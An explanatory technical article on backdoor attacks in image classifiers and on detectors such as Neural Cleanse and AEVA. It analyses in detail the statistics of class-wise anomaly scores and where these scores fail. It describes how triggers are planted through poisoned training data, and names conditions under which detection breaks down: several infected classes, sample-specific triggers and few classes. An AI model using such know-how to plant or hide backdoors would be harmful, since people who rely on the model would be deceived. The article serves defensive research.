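# Neural Cleanse, Perceptual-Based Detection and AEVA: How Class-Wise Anomaly Scores Detect Backdoors, and Where They Fail

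## Backdoors in image classifiers and what a detector has to work with

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or 43 kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into such a network that appears only when the picture contains a particular trigger, such as a small white square in one corner. The network then assigns any picture with the trigger to a target class that the attacker chose in advance, and classifies other pictures as usual. Some papers call backdoors "trojans" and the target class the "infected label".

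Backdoors are a practical worry because many users of a large network do not control all of its training. They hire a company to train it, download a finished model from a public repository, or train on pictures from sources they cannot check, and in each case somebody else can insert a backdoor. The user ends up with a working model, a modest collection of pictures and little idea of what happened in training. Neural Cleanse, perceptual-based detection and AEVA test models under these conditions. All three score every class and check whether one class's score is an outlier.

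### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard method comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, stamps the trigger on a random share of the training pictures, changes their labels to the target class and trains the network on the mixture of altered and unaltered pictures. The network learns the rule "white square means speed limit" because training pushes it to reproduce the labels it receives, and on the altered pictures the square predicts the label.

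Gu and colleagues tried this first on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another, and in the worst case 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the false label. They then moved to US traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and the network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

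The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered pictures that the model puts in the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) excludes test pictures that already belong to the target class, while *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes them. With ten equally common classes, this choice changes a rate of 90% by about one percentage point.

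Besides poisoning the training data, attackers can plant a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model or flipping single bits in the memory that stores it, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A detector that examines only the finished model does not need information about which method the attacker used.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

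A careful buyer tests a model on held-out pictures and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Those pictures are clean, so they don't trigger the backdoor. In the 90 single-digit attacks on MNIST, the error on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, and in some cases slightly below. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) repeated the BadNets attack on four tasks, using a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture as the trigger, and trained a clean model for each task as a comparison.

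| Task | Classes | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| Faces from videos (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 98.14% | 97.50% | 97.20% |
| Faces of public figures (PubFig) | 65 | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% |

The loss of accuracy on PubFig is not negligible, and Gu and colleagues reported a larger one. When they used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. But a buyer could see such a drop only by comparing the model with a clean version of it, which the buyer doesn't have. Without that comparison, the backdoored PubFig model, at 95.69% accuracy, looks like a good face recogniser.

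This sets backdoors apart from cruder forms of data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attacks meant to ruin a model outright cause a large fall in its ordinary performance figures. Routine monitoring usually catches this fall.

### The trigger as an equation

Wang and colleagues write the act of stamping a trigger on a picture in a general form:

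x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original picture and x′ the triggered one. The pattern Δ is an array of colours as large as the picture. The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, shared by all colour channels. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel; where m is 0, the original stays; values in between mix the two. For a white 4 × 4 square on a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, m is 1 at 16 positions and 0 at the other 1,008, and Δ is white at those 16. The sum of the mask's values, called its L1 norm or "mask norm", is then 16, the number of pixels replaced.

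The equation has a degenerate solution. If m is 1 everywhere and Δ is a photograph of a cat, the trigger replaces every picture with that photograph. Every class therefore has some trigger, in clean and backdoored models alike, so only a small trigger is suspicious.

A trigger can be small because it replaces only a few pixels or because it alters the whole picture only faintly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) describes an attack that blends a pair of black-framed glasses into photographs of faces, weighting the glasses at 0.2 and the original at 0.8. If an attacker spread a mask of 0.2 over an entire 32 × 32 picture, the change might be hard to see, but the mask norm would be about 205, nearly thirteen times that of the opaque square. Papers on faint triggers therefore often use a different equation, x′ = x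 + v, clipping the result to the valid range of colours and limiting the size of v. The "chess board" pattern in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) is added in this way and covers the whole image at an amplitude too low to notice.

In *AEVA*, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) concentrate on sparse masks because they argue that a network with a faint trigger would be useless in practice. If a barely visible change moves every picture into the target class, every picture must lie close to the boundary of that class, so small random disturbances would also cause errors. But the argument shows only that the network is sensitive in the direction of the trigger, and random noise seldom points that way. The overview by Guo, Tondi and Barni also reports an attack by Zhong and colleagues in which an imperceptible pattern succeeded more than 98% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set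 of small photographs in ten classes, and reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 0.5%.

Some triggers do not fit the equation with any fixed m and Δ. An attacker can warp the picture slightly, which moves pixels without adding anything foreign, or train a generator that makes a new pattern for each picture. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that methods which reconstruct a trigger work against reusable patches but have difficulty with such sample-specific triggers. A plain object does not fit the equation either if its position varies between pictures. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, found that when all the poisoned training pictures carry the object in the same place, a shift of one row or column at test time severely weakens the attack. In their formulation, the attacker fits the object into each scene separately,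 so every picture has its own mask.

### False labels and true ones

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images carry false labels. Anyone who looks at the training data may notice a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. Turner and colleagues showed that finding such images takes little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it on a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and ranked the images by how poorly the classifier's output matched the label. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the worst 300 or so.

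Clean-label poisoning avoids the mismatch by altering only pictures that already belong to the target class. Simply stamping the trigger on them and leaving the labels alone mostly fails, because the network can classify the pictures correctly without using the trigger. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues got above 50% attack success for only one class. They then made the poisoned pictures harder for the network to recognise, though still plausible to a person, so that the trigger became easier to learn than the picture's other features.

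The difference matters less to someone who has only the finished model than to someone who guards the training data, because both kinds of poisoning are meant to produce a network that classifies inputs containing the trigger as the target class.

### Which classes the trigger redirects

In the simplest attack, which Popovic and colleagues call "All2One", the trigger makes the model classify images of every class as one target class. In a "One2One" attack, the trigger affects only one source class, such as stop signs. In an "All2All" attack, each class has its own target. Gu and colleagues built one that made the model classify each digit i as i + 1.

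A source-specific trigger is hard to find for any method that looks for one small change that moves all pictures into a class, because the trigger moves only some of them. A change that also moves the rest has to be larger, so the target class may no longer look unusual. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) base their detector on this approach in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. It takes a lot of computation, since 43 traffic signs give 1,806 ordered pairs. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis also observed that a trigger trained on one source class can redirect pictures from other classes, which they call "collateral damage" and which helps the defender somewhat.

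### What the defender has

A defender can act at three stages. Before or during training, the defender can search the data for poisoned images. Once the model is in use, the defender can screen each incoming image for a trigger. Post-training detection comes between these stages, when the defender has the finished model but not its training data. A company that buys a classifier, someone who inherits an old system whose training data are lost, and the user of a phone app are all in this position.

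Detectors for this situation differ in how much of the model they need to see.

A defender who has the network's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel of a candidate trigger would affect the network's output. Neural Cleanse uses these gradients to improve the whole trigger at every step.

If the model returns only its probabilities for each class, the defender can still change the candidate slightly and see whether the probability of the suspected class rises or falls. This takes many more queries, but each one gives some information.

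Hard-label access gives a detector the least information, because the model returns only the name of a class. Most small changes to a trigger then have no visible effect, since the predicted class changes only when an image is already close to a decision boundary. AEVA is a method for this case. The literature uses "black-box" for both this case and the previous one, and sometimes more loosely. Guo, Li and Liu point out that one earlier detector presented as black-box needs the model's parameters.

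The defender also needs some clean, correctly labelled pictures. AEVA assumes 40 per class. Wang and colleagues used the training set in their main experiments, which is more data than a real buyer would have, but they report similar results with test data. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis give the example of two collections of dog photographs, one used to train the model and the other available for testing it. Such a test collection is too small to train a replacement model.

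Some detectors learn from many other models, some clean and some backdoored. A buyer with one model and little computing power cannot do that, and so has no outside standard for how large a trigger should be. There is no universal figure either, because the range of the mask norm depends on the image size. The natural substitute is to compare the model's classes with each other.

### One class that stands apart

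The comparison works as follows. The defender treats each class in turn as a possible target and computes a score for it, such as the norm of the smallest mask that sends nearly all clean pictures to that class. Suppose class t really is the target and the attacker's trigger has size |T|. That trigger already does the job, so the smallest change that does it can be no larger than |T|. For an uninfected class there is no such shortcut, and the change has to overcome the real differences between, say, a stop sign and a warning sign. Wang and colleagues put the expectation in one line, where δ(t) is the smallest change that sends every picture to class t:

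δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ the smallest δ(i) among all other classes i

The left-hand part follows almost from logic alone if the trigger works on every source class and the search finds the smallest change. The right-hand part, "much smaller than", is an empirical assumption. The defender tests it by checking whether one class is an outlier, usually with the anomaly index, which measures how far a class's score lies from the median in units of the scores' typical spread. The score does not have to be a mask norm, and in AEVA an infected class has an unusually high score instead of a low one.

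All of this assumes a fixed list of classes, most of them uninfected. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) explains that a detector uses the uninfected classes to estimate which scores are normal, and that this estimate is poor when there are few classes. With only two, as in a test that separates diseased from healthy patients, the method cannot work because two scores are always equally far from their midpoint, so neither can be an outlier. Systems that draw boxes around objects or label every pixel pose a different problem, because their output is not a single class from a list. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences built for whole-image classification do not automatically work for these systems.

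Several backdoors in one model cause the same problem as too few classes. Wang and colleagues assume that most labels stay uninfected, because an attacker who values stealth would not risk planting many backdoors. The BadNets results give this assumption little support. In the attack that shifted every digit by one, all ten classes were targets, yet the average error on clean pictures was 0.03 percentage points lower than the clean network's. On a simple task, at least, an attacker can infect every class without reducing accuracy on clean pictures.

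A detector can also flag a clean model, since a class may be an outlier for innocent reasons. Some classes look so alike that a small change to an image is enough to turn one into the other, and the 2019 detector of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis includes a correction for this. NIST cites a more general result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Popovic and colleagues accept this and count any small trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. That may be enough for a user who only wants a safe model, but determining whether an attacker tampered with the model requires evidence beyond the outlier.

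## From class scores to the threshold of -2: the statistics

The anomaly index measures how far one class stands apart from the others, relative to how much the others differ among themselves. A mask that replaces 20 pixels is unusual if the other nine masks replace between 60 and 81 pixels each, but not if they range from 15 to 200.

### From ten mask norms to one index

Take an invented model with ten classes and these mask norms:

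20, 60, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 77, 81

The first class, with a score of 20, looks like the target of a backdoor. A familiar check is to count how many standard deviations that score lies below the mean. The mean is 65.2 and the standard deviation is 17.0, so it lies 2.7 standard deviations below. But the low score itself inflates the standard deviation, which is only 6.6 for the other nine classes. An extreme value also pulls the mean towards itself, and in a small set these two effects limit how many standard deviations from the mean any value can lie. For ten values the limit is 2.85, however extreme the value is.

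Medians avoid the problem. The median of the ten norms is 69, halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest. The distances of the norms from 69 are, in order, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 49. The median of these distances, 5, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). If the first mask had a norm of 2 instead of 20, the median and the MAD would not change.

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre, so the MAD of many such scores is close to 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, write the factor as 1/Φ⁻¹(3/4), where Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 0.6745 is the point with three quarters of a standard normal distribution below it.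 A quarter of the distribution lies above that point and a quarter lies below its negative, which leaves half in between.

The signed anomaly index of a class is then:

(score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

In the example the denominator is 1.4826 × 5 = 7.41, and the ten classes come out as follows.

| Mask norm | 20 | 60 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 77 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
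| Distance from median | -49 | -9 | -5 | -3 | -1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Signed index | -6.6 | -1.2 | -0.7 | -0.4 | -0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The factor matters when comparing results. Without it, the first class would have an index of -9.8, and a threshold of -2 would lie only 1.35 standard deviations below the median. About 9% of normally distributed scores would fall below that threshold.

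With the factor included, the threshold of 2 corresponds to two standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution. About 95.4% of the distribution lies within that distance, and the remaining 4.6% is split equally between the two tails. This cut-off is lenient by general statistical standards. Real Statistics' *Identifying Outliers using MAD* gives 2.5 and 3 as the usual multiples for normal data, which leave 1.24% and 0.27% of the values outside.

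### Which side is suspicious

In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues use the absolute distance from the median as their index. They mark a class as infected if its index is above 2 and it lies at the small end of the distribution, which is equivalent to a signed index below -2. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, write the index with the smallest norm in the numerator, which also restricts the test to the small side. This restriction is needed because an unusually large norm only means that a class is hard to reach.

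In AEVA, unusually high scores are suspicious, rather than low ones. Its score, the global adversarial peak (GAP), measures how strongly the change that pushes pictures into a class concentrates on a single pixel. A backdoor makes this value large, so an infected class has a high positive index. The rule "below -2", applied unchanged, would accept every infected class and flag only classes whose changes are spread unusually evenly. The rule fits AEVA only if the sign is reversed, and Guo and colleagues use a stricter cut-off of 4, which they chose on a separate set of models.

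Published descriptions sometimes get the direction of the threshold wrong. In an appendix to *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write that Neural Cleanse has a threshold of 2.0 and that a model with a lower index is backdoored. Their own results follow the correct rule. They report average indices between 1.55 and 1.72 for their backdoored models and count all of these models as undetected, whereas the rule in the appendix would have detected every model with an index in that range. The error may come from mixing the two conventions, since "below" is right for the signed index and "above" for the absolute one. To interpret a published anomaly index, a reader needs to know which convention applies, which score the index is based on and whether the calculation includes the factor 1.4826.

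### When infected classes become the norm

The median and the MAD describe the majority. They represent clean classes only as long as clean classes are the majority, and a second invented model shows how abruptly the method fails when they are not. Half of its ten classes are targets of a backdoor:

20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 68, 70, 72, 74, 77

The median is now 48, in the gap between the two groups. Every class is between 20 and 29 away from it, and the MAD is 24. The lowest signed index is (20 − 48)/(1.4826 × 24) = -0.8, so the rule flags nothing. Smaller triggers would not help the defender, because even a mask norm of zero would have an index of only -1.3 with the same median and MAD.

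With one infected class fewer, the rule catches every infected class. If four infected classes have norms of 20, 22, 24 and 26 and the six clean ones have 68, 70, 72, 74, 77 and 81, the median is 69 again and the MAD is 10, so all four infected classes have an index between -3.3 and -2.9. With six infected classes at 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 and four clean ones at 70, 72, 74 and 77, the median falls among the infected classes. None of them has an index below -0.8, while the clean classes have indices between 3.5 and 4.0. A program that ignored the sign would flag the four clean classes and none of the infected ones.

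The breakdown point describes this limit. It is the largest share of values that can be arbitrarily wrong without making an estimate arbitrarily wrong too. It is zero for the mean. For the median and the MAD, it approaches one half as the number of values grows, but Park and colleagues show that it is lower in small sets. Both measures can withstand four corrupted values out of ten, or 21 out of 43, as in the German traffic sign data.

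These figures are upper limits for a detector. Below the breakdown point, the MAD is guaranteed only to stay finite, and it can grow enough to hide a backdoor well before reaching that point. It doubled from 5 to 10 between the first example and the one with four infected classes. If the clean classes had been more spread out, or the triggers larger, the infected classes' indices would have risen above -2. In practice, both detectors become unreliable below these limits. Wang and colleagues could detect at most three infected digits out of ten, and Guo and colleagues attribute a similar weakness in AEVA to the MAD test.

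### What the 95% refers to

The meaning of the 95% figure has changed from paper to paper. In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues write that a data point with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% "of being an outlier". Later they give models with an index above 3 a probability of more than 99.7% "of being an infected model". Qiu and colleagues apply this second reading to the threshold of 2, and state that any model with an index above it is "more than 95% likely to be a backdoored model". Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, write that such an index means the model has a backdoor "with 95% confidence".

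The normal distribution supports none of these statements. It implies that a randomly picked clean class has about a 5% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations from the centre in either direction. Neural Cleanse looks only at small norms, so the relevant probability is about half that, 2.3%. Both probabilities apply only to clean classes. Calculating the probability of a backdoor from the index also requires knowing how common backdoors are and how often the detector finds them.

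Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 ten-class models, ten of which have a backdoor, and the detector finds all ten. If 21% of the clean models have at least one class scoring below -2, a figure derived below, the test also flags about 204 clean models, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If half of the 1,000 models had a backdoor, about 83% of the flagged models would have one. Experiments often resemble this second case (Guo and colleagues built 240 infected and 240 benign models for each task), while a buyer browsing a public repository may be closer to the first.

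A class can have a low index even if its trigger is not small. If ten classes have norms of 64, 69, 69, 70, 70, 70, 70, 71, 71 and 72, the median is 70 and the MAD is 1, so the first class has an index of -4.0. Yet its mask is only 9% smaller than the typical one and gives an attacker hardly any shortcut. The index is extreme because the other norms vary so little. It therefore makes sense to check the norm and the recovered trigger before drawing a conclusion from the index.

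### One test for every class

The detector examines every class and reports the most extreme one, which raises the chance of a false alarm far above the 2.3% for a single class. If the scores of the clean classes are independent and normal, with a known true centre and spread, each class stays above -2 with a probability of 97.7%. All ten classes of a clean model stay above -2 with a probability of 0.977¹⁰, or about 79%, so at least one falls below it in about 21% of clean models. The same calculation for other thresholds and numbers of classes gives the following shares of clean models with at least one flagged class.

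| Threshold | Clean classes below it | 10 classes | 43 classes | 100 classes | 1,283 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 2.3% | 21% | 63% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| -2.5 | 0.62% | 6% | 23% | 46% | nearly 100% |
| -3 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 5.6% | 13% | 82% |
| -4 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.14% | 0.3% | 4% |

The same threshold therefore gives different false-alarm rates for a digit classifier and a face recogniser. To limit false alarms to 5% of clean models under these assumptions, a defender would need a threshold of about -2.6 for ten classes, -3.0 for 43, -3.3 for 100 and -3.9 for 1,283.

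The assumptions behind the normal calculation are questionable, and the results for YouTube Face, a data set with 1,283 people, only partly agree with it. By that calculation, about 29 clean classes should fall below -2 in any model of this size. Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 uninfected classes in their backdoored model, which is close to that number. But they report that no class fell below -2 in the clean model for the same task, so the scores in that model are very unlikely to have followed a normal distribution. The table is therefore a guide to how false alarms grow with the number of classes, but measuring their actual rate requires tests on clean models.

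A detector can also build the number of classes into the test. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, do this with a different class score, the largest margin by which any input can make the network prefer that class to all others. As in AEVA, a large score is suspicious. They set aside the class with the highest score, r_max, fit a distribution H₀ to the scores of the other classes, and compute, for K classes:

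p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1)

H₀(r_max) is the probability that a single clean class scores below r_max. Raising it to the power K − 1 gives the probability that K − 1 clean classes all score below r_max, so p is the probability that at least one of them scores as high as the suspect class. The method reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. For scores that are suspicious when small, the same formula works with the direction reversed. If the scores are normally distributed, a class with an index of exactly -2 has a p of 0.19 in a model with ten classes and 0.62 in a model with 43. Both values are above 0.05, so the method would not report a backdoor in either model.

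Leaving the suspect out also makes an infected class stand out more. In the first example, the nine clean classes alone have a median of 70 and a MAD of 4, which would move the infected class from -6.6 to -8.4. But when there is no backdoor, the method removes the largest clean score before estimating the spread from the rest, so the estimate tends to be too small and p somewhat too low. Wang and colleagues state that p is uniformly distributed for clean models, which is exactly true only if H₀ is known in advance.

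### A spread estimated from ten scores

The 21% false-alarm rate for a clean ten-class model assumes that the spread of the scores is known. A defender has to estimate it from the same ten scores, which makes false alarms more likely.

With two classes, the rule never flags anything, because the absolute index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, as Qiu and colleagues prove. With three classes, the rule flags too often. The median is the middle score and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps, so the lowest class falls below -2 whenever the lower gap is at least about three times the upper one. For three independent normal scores, this happens 23% of the time, compared with 7% if the spread were known.

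With ten classes the distortion is smaller but still present, for two reasons. One is that the scaled MAD underestimates the standard deviation on average in small sets. Park and colleagues simulated groups of five normally distributed values and found an average shortfall of 18%. The formulas they fitted to their simulations give a shortfall of about 8% for ten values, although they recommend these formulas only for more than 100 values. With an 8% shortfall, a nominal threshold of -2 would lie at -1.84 standard deviations, and the share of clean ten-class models with a flagged class would rise from 21% to about 28%. Park and colleagues correct the bias by dividing the MAD by a factor that depends on the number of values. The published formulas for Neural Cleanse and AEVA use only the constant 1.4826.

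The other reason is that the estimate varies a lot from one set of scores to the next, because the MAD trades precision for resistance to outliers. For large normal samples, its efficiency relative to the standard deviation is 0.37, so it needs about 2.7 times as many values to reach the same precision. With ten scores, the standard deviation is typically off by about 23%, and the scaled MAD by about 38% if the large-sample ratio holds.

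Errors of this size raise the overall false-alarm rate, because a MAD that is too small adds far more false alarms than one that is too large removes. If the scaled MAD is 0.6 times the true standard deviation, the threshold lies at only -1.2 true standard deviations, and roughly 71% of clean ten-class models would have a class below it. If the scaled MAD is 1.3 times the true standard deviation, about 5% would. A MAD that is too large can also hide a real backdoor, because it moves every class's score towards zero.

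### Skewed scores

A mask norm cannot be negative, and its distribution need not be symmetric. Neural Cleanse acknowledges this in a footnote and says later work had shown that the MAD can also be used for asymmetric distributions. The MAD is a reasonable measure of spread for such distributions, but the correspondence between an index of 2 and a probability of 95% assumes a normal distribution and does not hold for skewed scores.

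Suppose first that the scores have a long upper tail, because a few classes need very large masks while most need moderate ones. The lower tail is then short, and clean classes fall below -2 less often than the table suggests. This would fit the clean YouTube Face model, in which no class fell below -2. The detector may also be unable to flag any class. Since the smallest possible norm is zero, the lowest possible index is -median / (1.4826 × MAD). Once the MAD exceeds about a third of the median, the index cannot reach -2, however small the trigger.

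The same skew produces false alarms in a detector that flags large scores. If the scores of clean classes followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, 12% of them would have an index above 2 and 2.9% would have one above 4, compared with 0.003% above 4 under a normal distribution. About a quarter of clean ten-class models would then have at least one class above 4. Nobody has shown that AEVA's scores are exponential, but each one is the maximum of many values, and maxima tend to have a longer upper tail than lower tail.

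Skew in the other direction causes false alarms in Neural Cleanse. A few clean classes that closely resemble many others are enough to give the scores of a model with no backdoor a long lower tail.

One response is to replace the normal curve with a distribution that suits the scores. In MM-BD, Wang and colleagues use a Gamma distribution for H₀, which allows only positive values and can have a long upper tail. But a model with ten classes leaves just nine scores for fitting the distribution, too few to estimate the far end of the tail well, and the test's result depends on that part.

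## Neural Cleanse: the method and its authors' experiments

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign nearly every clean image to that class. It then compares the norms of the resulting masks using an anomaly index.

### A shortcut into the target class

Wang and colleagues explain the idea behind their method with three classes, A, B and C, that lie side by side along a line. In a clean model, a picture of class C becomes an A only by moving along the line past all of B. A backdoor with target class A adds a second direction, which measures how strongly the trigger is present. A picture that moves far enough in this direction becomes an A wherever it started on the line. The length of that move is the size of the trigger, |T|, so no picture of B or C has to change by more than |T| to become an A.

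This is the reasoning behind the bound δ(t) ≤ |T|. It does not cover a badly trained trigger that fails on some classes, or one that the attacker limits to certain source classes.

The developers tried two other ideas before this one, and both failed, as one of them describes in the dissertation *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020). First, they assumed that the neurons behind a backdoor barely activate on clean pictures, and removed the least active ones. Removing 78.1% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of a traffic-sign model lowered its accuracy to 60.4%, but the attack still succeeded more than 82% of the time. Next, they computed which weights in the last layer would change most if training continued on clean pictures alone, and checked whether these weights led mainly to one class. The weights did so in an MNIST model, but not in the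 traffic-sign model, where the backdoor worked by lowering the scores of the other classes. Searching for small triggers avoids both problems because it depends only on how the model classifies altered pictures, not on where in the network the backdoor is.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

For each class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that make this quantity as small as possible over a set of clean pictures x:

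ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the picture with the candidate trigger, and |m| is the mask norm. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to class t. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%, so a small value means the trigger works. The second term penalises large masks.

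The number λ sets how much the mask's size counts relative to the cross-entropy. If λ were 0.01, for example, removing ten pixels from the mask would make up for an increase of up to 0.1 in the cross-entropy. With a very small λ the search barely shrinks the mask, and with a very large one it shrinks the mask until the trigger stops working. The right value may differ between classes, so the method adjusts λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the pictures classified as t.

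The published code for the search, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts with λ at zero, so it first looks for any trigger that works. Once at least 99% of the pictures are classified as the target class in ten consecutive steps, the program sets λ to a preset positive value. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten successful steps in a row and divides it by about 1.8 after ten unsuccessful ones. The program keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99%, and stops when λ has moved both up and down and the best mask has hardly shrunk for 20 steps. If no mask reaches 99%, it returns the last one it tried, so the comparison between classes can include masks that fall short of that threshold.

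At each step, the Adam optimiser uses gradients to adjust all the values of the mask and the pattern together, while the network's weights stay fixed. This does not guarantee finding the smallest possible mask. Where the mask is close to zero, for instance, changing the pattern's colour barely changes the picture, so the gradient gives little information about which colour would help there. Missing the smallest mask for a clean class usually does little harm, but if the search misses it for the target class, that class may no longer stand out from the others.

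The 99% requirement also loosens the bound, because a mask might have to be larger than the real trigger to reach 99%. In three of the four BadNets models, the attacker's trigger succeeded on only 97.0% to 97.4% of the test pictures. In the experiments the mask was always smaller than the real trigger, and Wang and colleagues found that detection was not sensitive to the exact percentage.

### A shorter search for many classes

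The search time is proportional to the number of classes. For YouTube Face, which has 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues estimated that it would take up to 17 days for the two largest face recognisers in the experiments, which have 2,622 classes and a bigger network.

Neural Cleanse reports that the search finds a rough trigger within a few iterations and spends most of its remaining time refining it. A shorter version of the search starts by running a few iterations for every class and ranking the classes by mask norm after each one. This stage stops when more than 50 of the 100 classes with the smallest masks stay the same between iterations ten times in a row. The search is then completed for those 100 classes and for another 100 picked at random. The random classes help estimate the usual size and spread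 of the masks, since the 100 smallest masks alone would make a small mask look normal.

On YouTube Face, the first stage took 35 minutes and the second took 44, together a quarter of the time needed for the full search. The infected class had an anomaly index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 in the full search.

This works only if the infected class ranks near the top early on. In YouTube Face, its rank settled after about 12 iterations. Shen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), using a sample of 400 backdoored models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. The true target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of the models after a brief initial search, and in about 90% after a much longer one. In one model with 14 classes, the target was not among the top five after ten steps, although its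 trigger worked on every source class.

Shen and colleagues also ran the shortened search as a detector, keeping the 20% of classes or class pairs with the smallest early masks. It correctly classified only 51% to 58% of the models in the second to fourth rounds of the competition, hardly better than guessing. Many of these backdoors affected a single source class, which makes an early ranking less reliable, so the figures do not apply directly to a model like YouTube Face. But they show that a clean result from the shortened search is weaker evidence than one from the full search.

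### Six infected models and their clean counterparts

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models. Four were BadNets models for MNIST, GTSRB, YouTube Face and PubFig, with a white square as the trigger and poisoned pictures making up 10% to 20% of the training data. The other two came from the developers of the Trojan Attack, an earlier method that designs a trigger to produce a strong response in particular neurons and does not need the original training data. Both models recognise 2,622 faces. The trigger in "Trojan Square" is a square, and the one in "Trojan Watermark" combines text and a symbol. Each trigger covers 7% of the picture. The square succeeds 99.9% of the time and the watermark 97.6%.

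In all six infected models, the class with the smallest mask had an anomaly index above 3 (a signed index below -3). In the clean versions, the highest index was below 2. The infected class always had a much smaller mask than any uninfected class in the same model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search with half of the test pictures instead of the training pictures, the indices were again above 3 for the infected models and below 2 for the clean ones.

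The separation is clear, but the sample is small. The two Trojan models share one clean counterpart, so there were only five clean models. The method detected all six backdoored models and raised no false alarms on the clean ones, but at the 95% confidence level, its true detection rate could be as low as 61% and its true false-alarm rate as high as 45%. The six backdoors are also similar, since each has one target class and one fixed patch that works on pictures of every class. Yao concedes that although a single threshold worked in these experiments, users might have to recalibrate it for a different system.

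### The clean classes it flagged

Neural Cleanse flagged only the target class in four of the six infected models. In the other two, it also flagged clean classes: 23 in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. The YouTube Face count is close to the 29 that a normal distribution predicts, but the same calculation does not match the results for the other large models.

| Model | Classes | Clean classes below -2 if scores are normal | Clean classes flagged |
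|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face, infected | 1,283 | 29 | 23 |
| YouTube Face, clean | 1,283 | 29 | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 60 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 60 | 0 |
| Clean counterpart of both Trojan models | 2,622 | 60 | 0 |

The last three rows come from the shortened search, which runs to completion only for the 100 most promising classes. That is more than the 60 or so expected under the normal distribution.

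If the scores in the clean YouTube Face model were independent and normal, the chance that no class falls below -2 would be less than one in a trillion. The scores' lower tail must be much shorter than that of a normal distribution, which fits the skew towards large masks described earlier.

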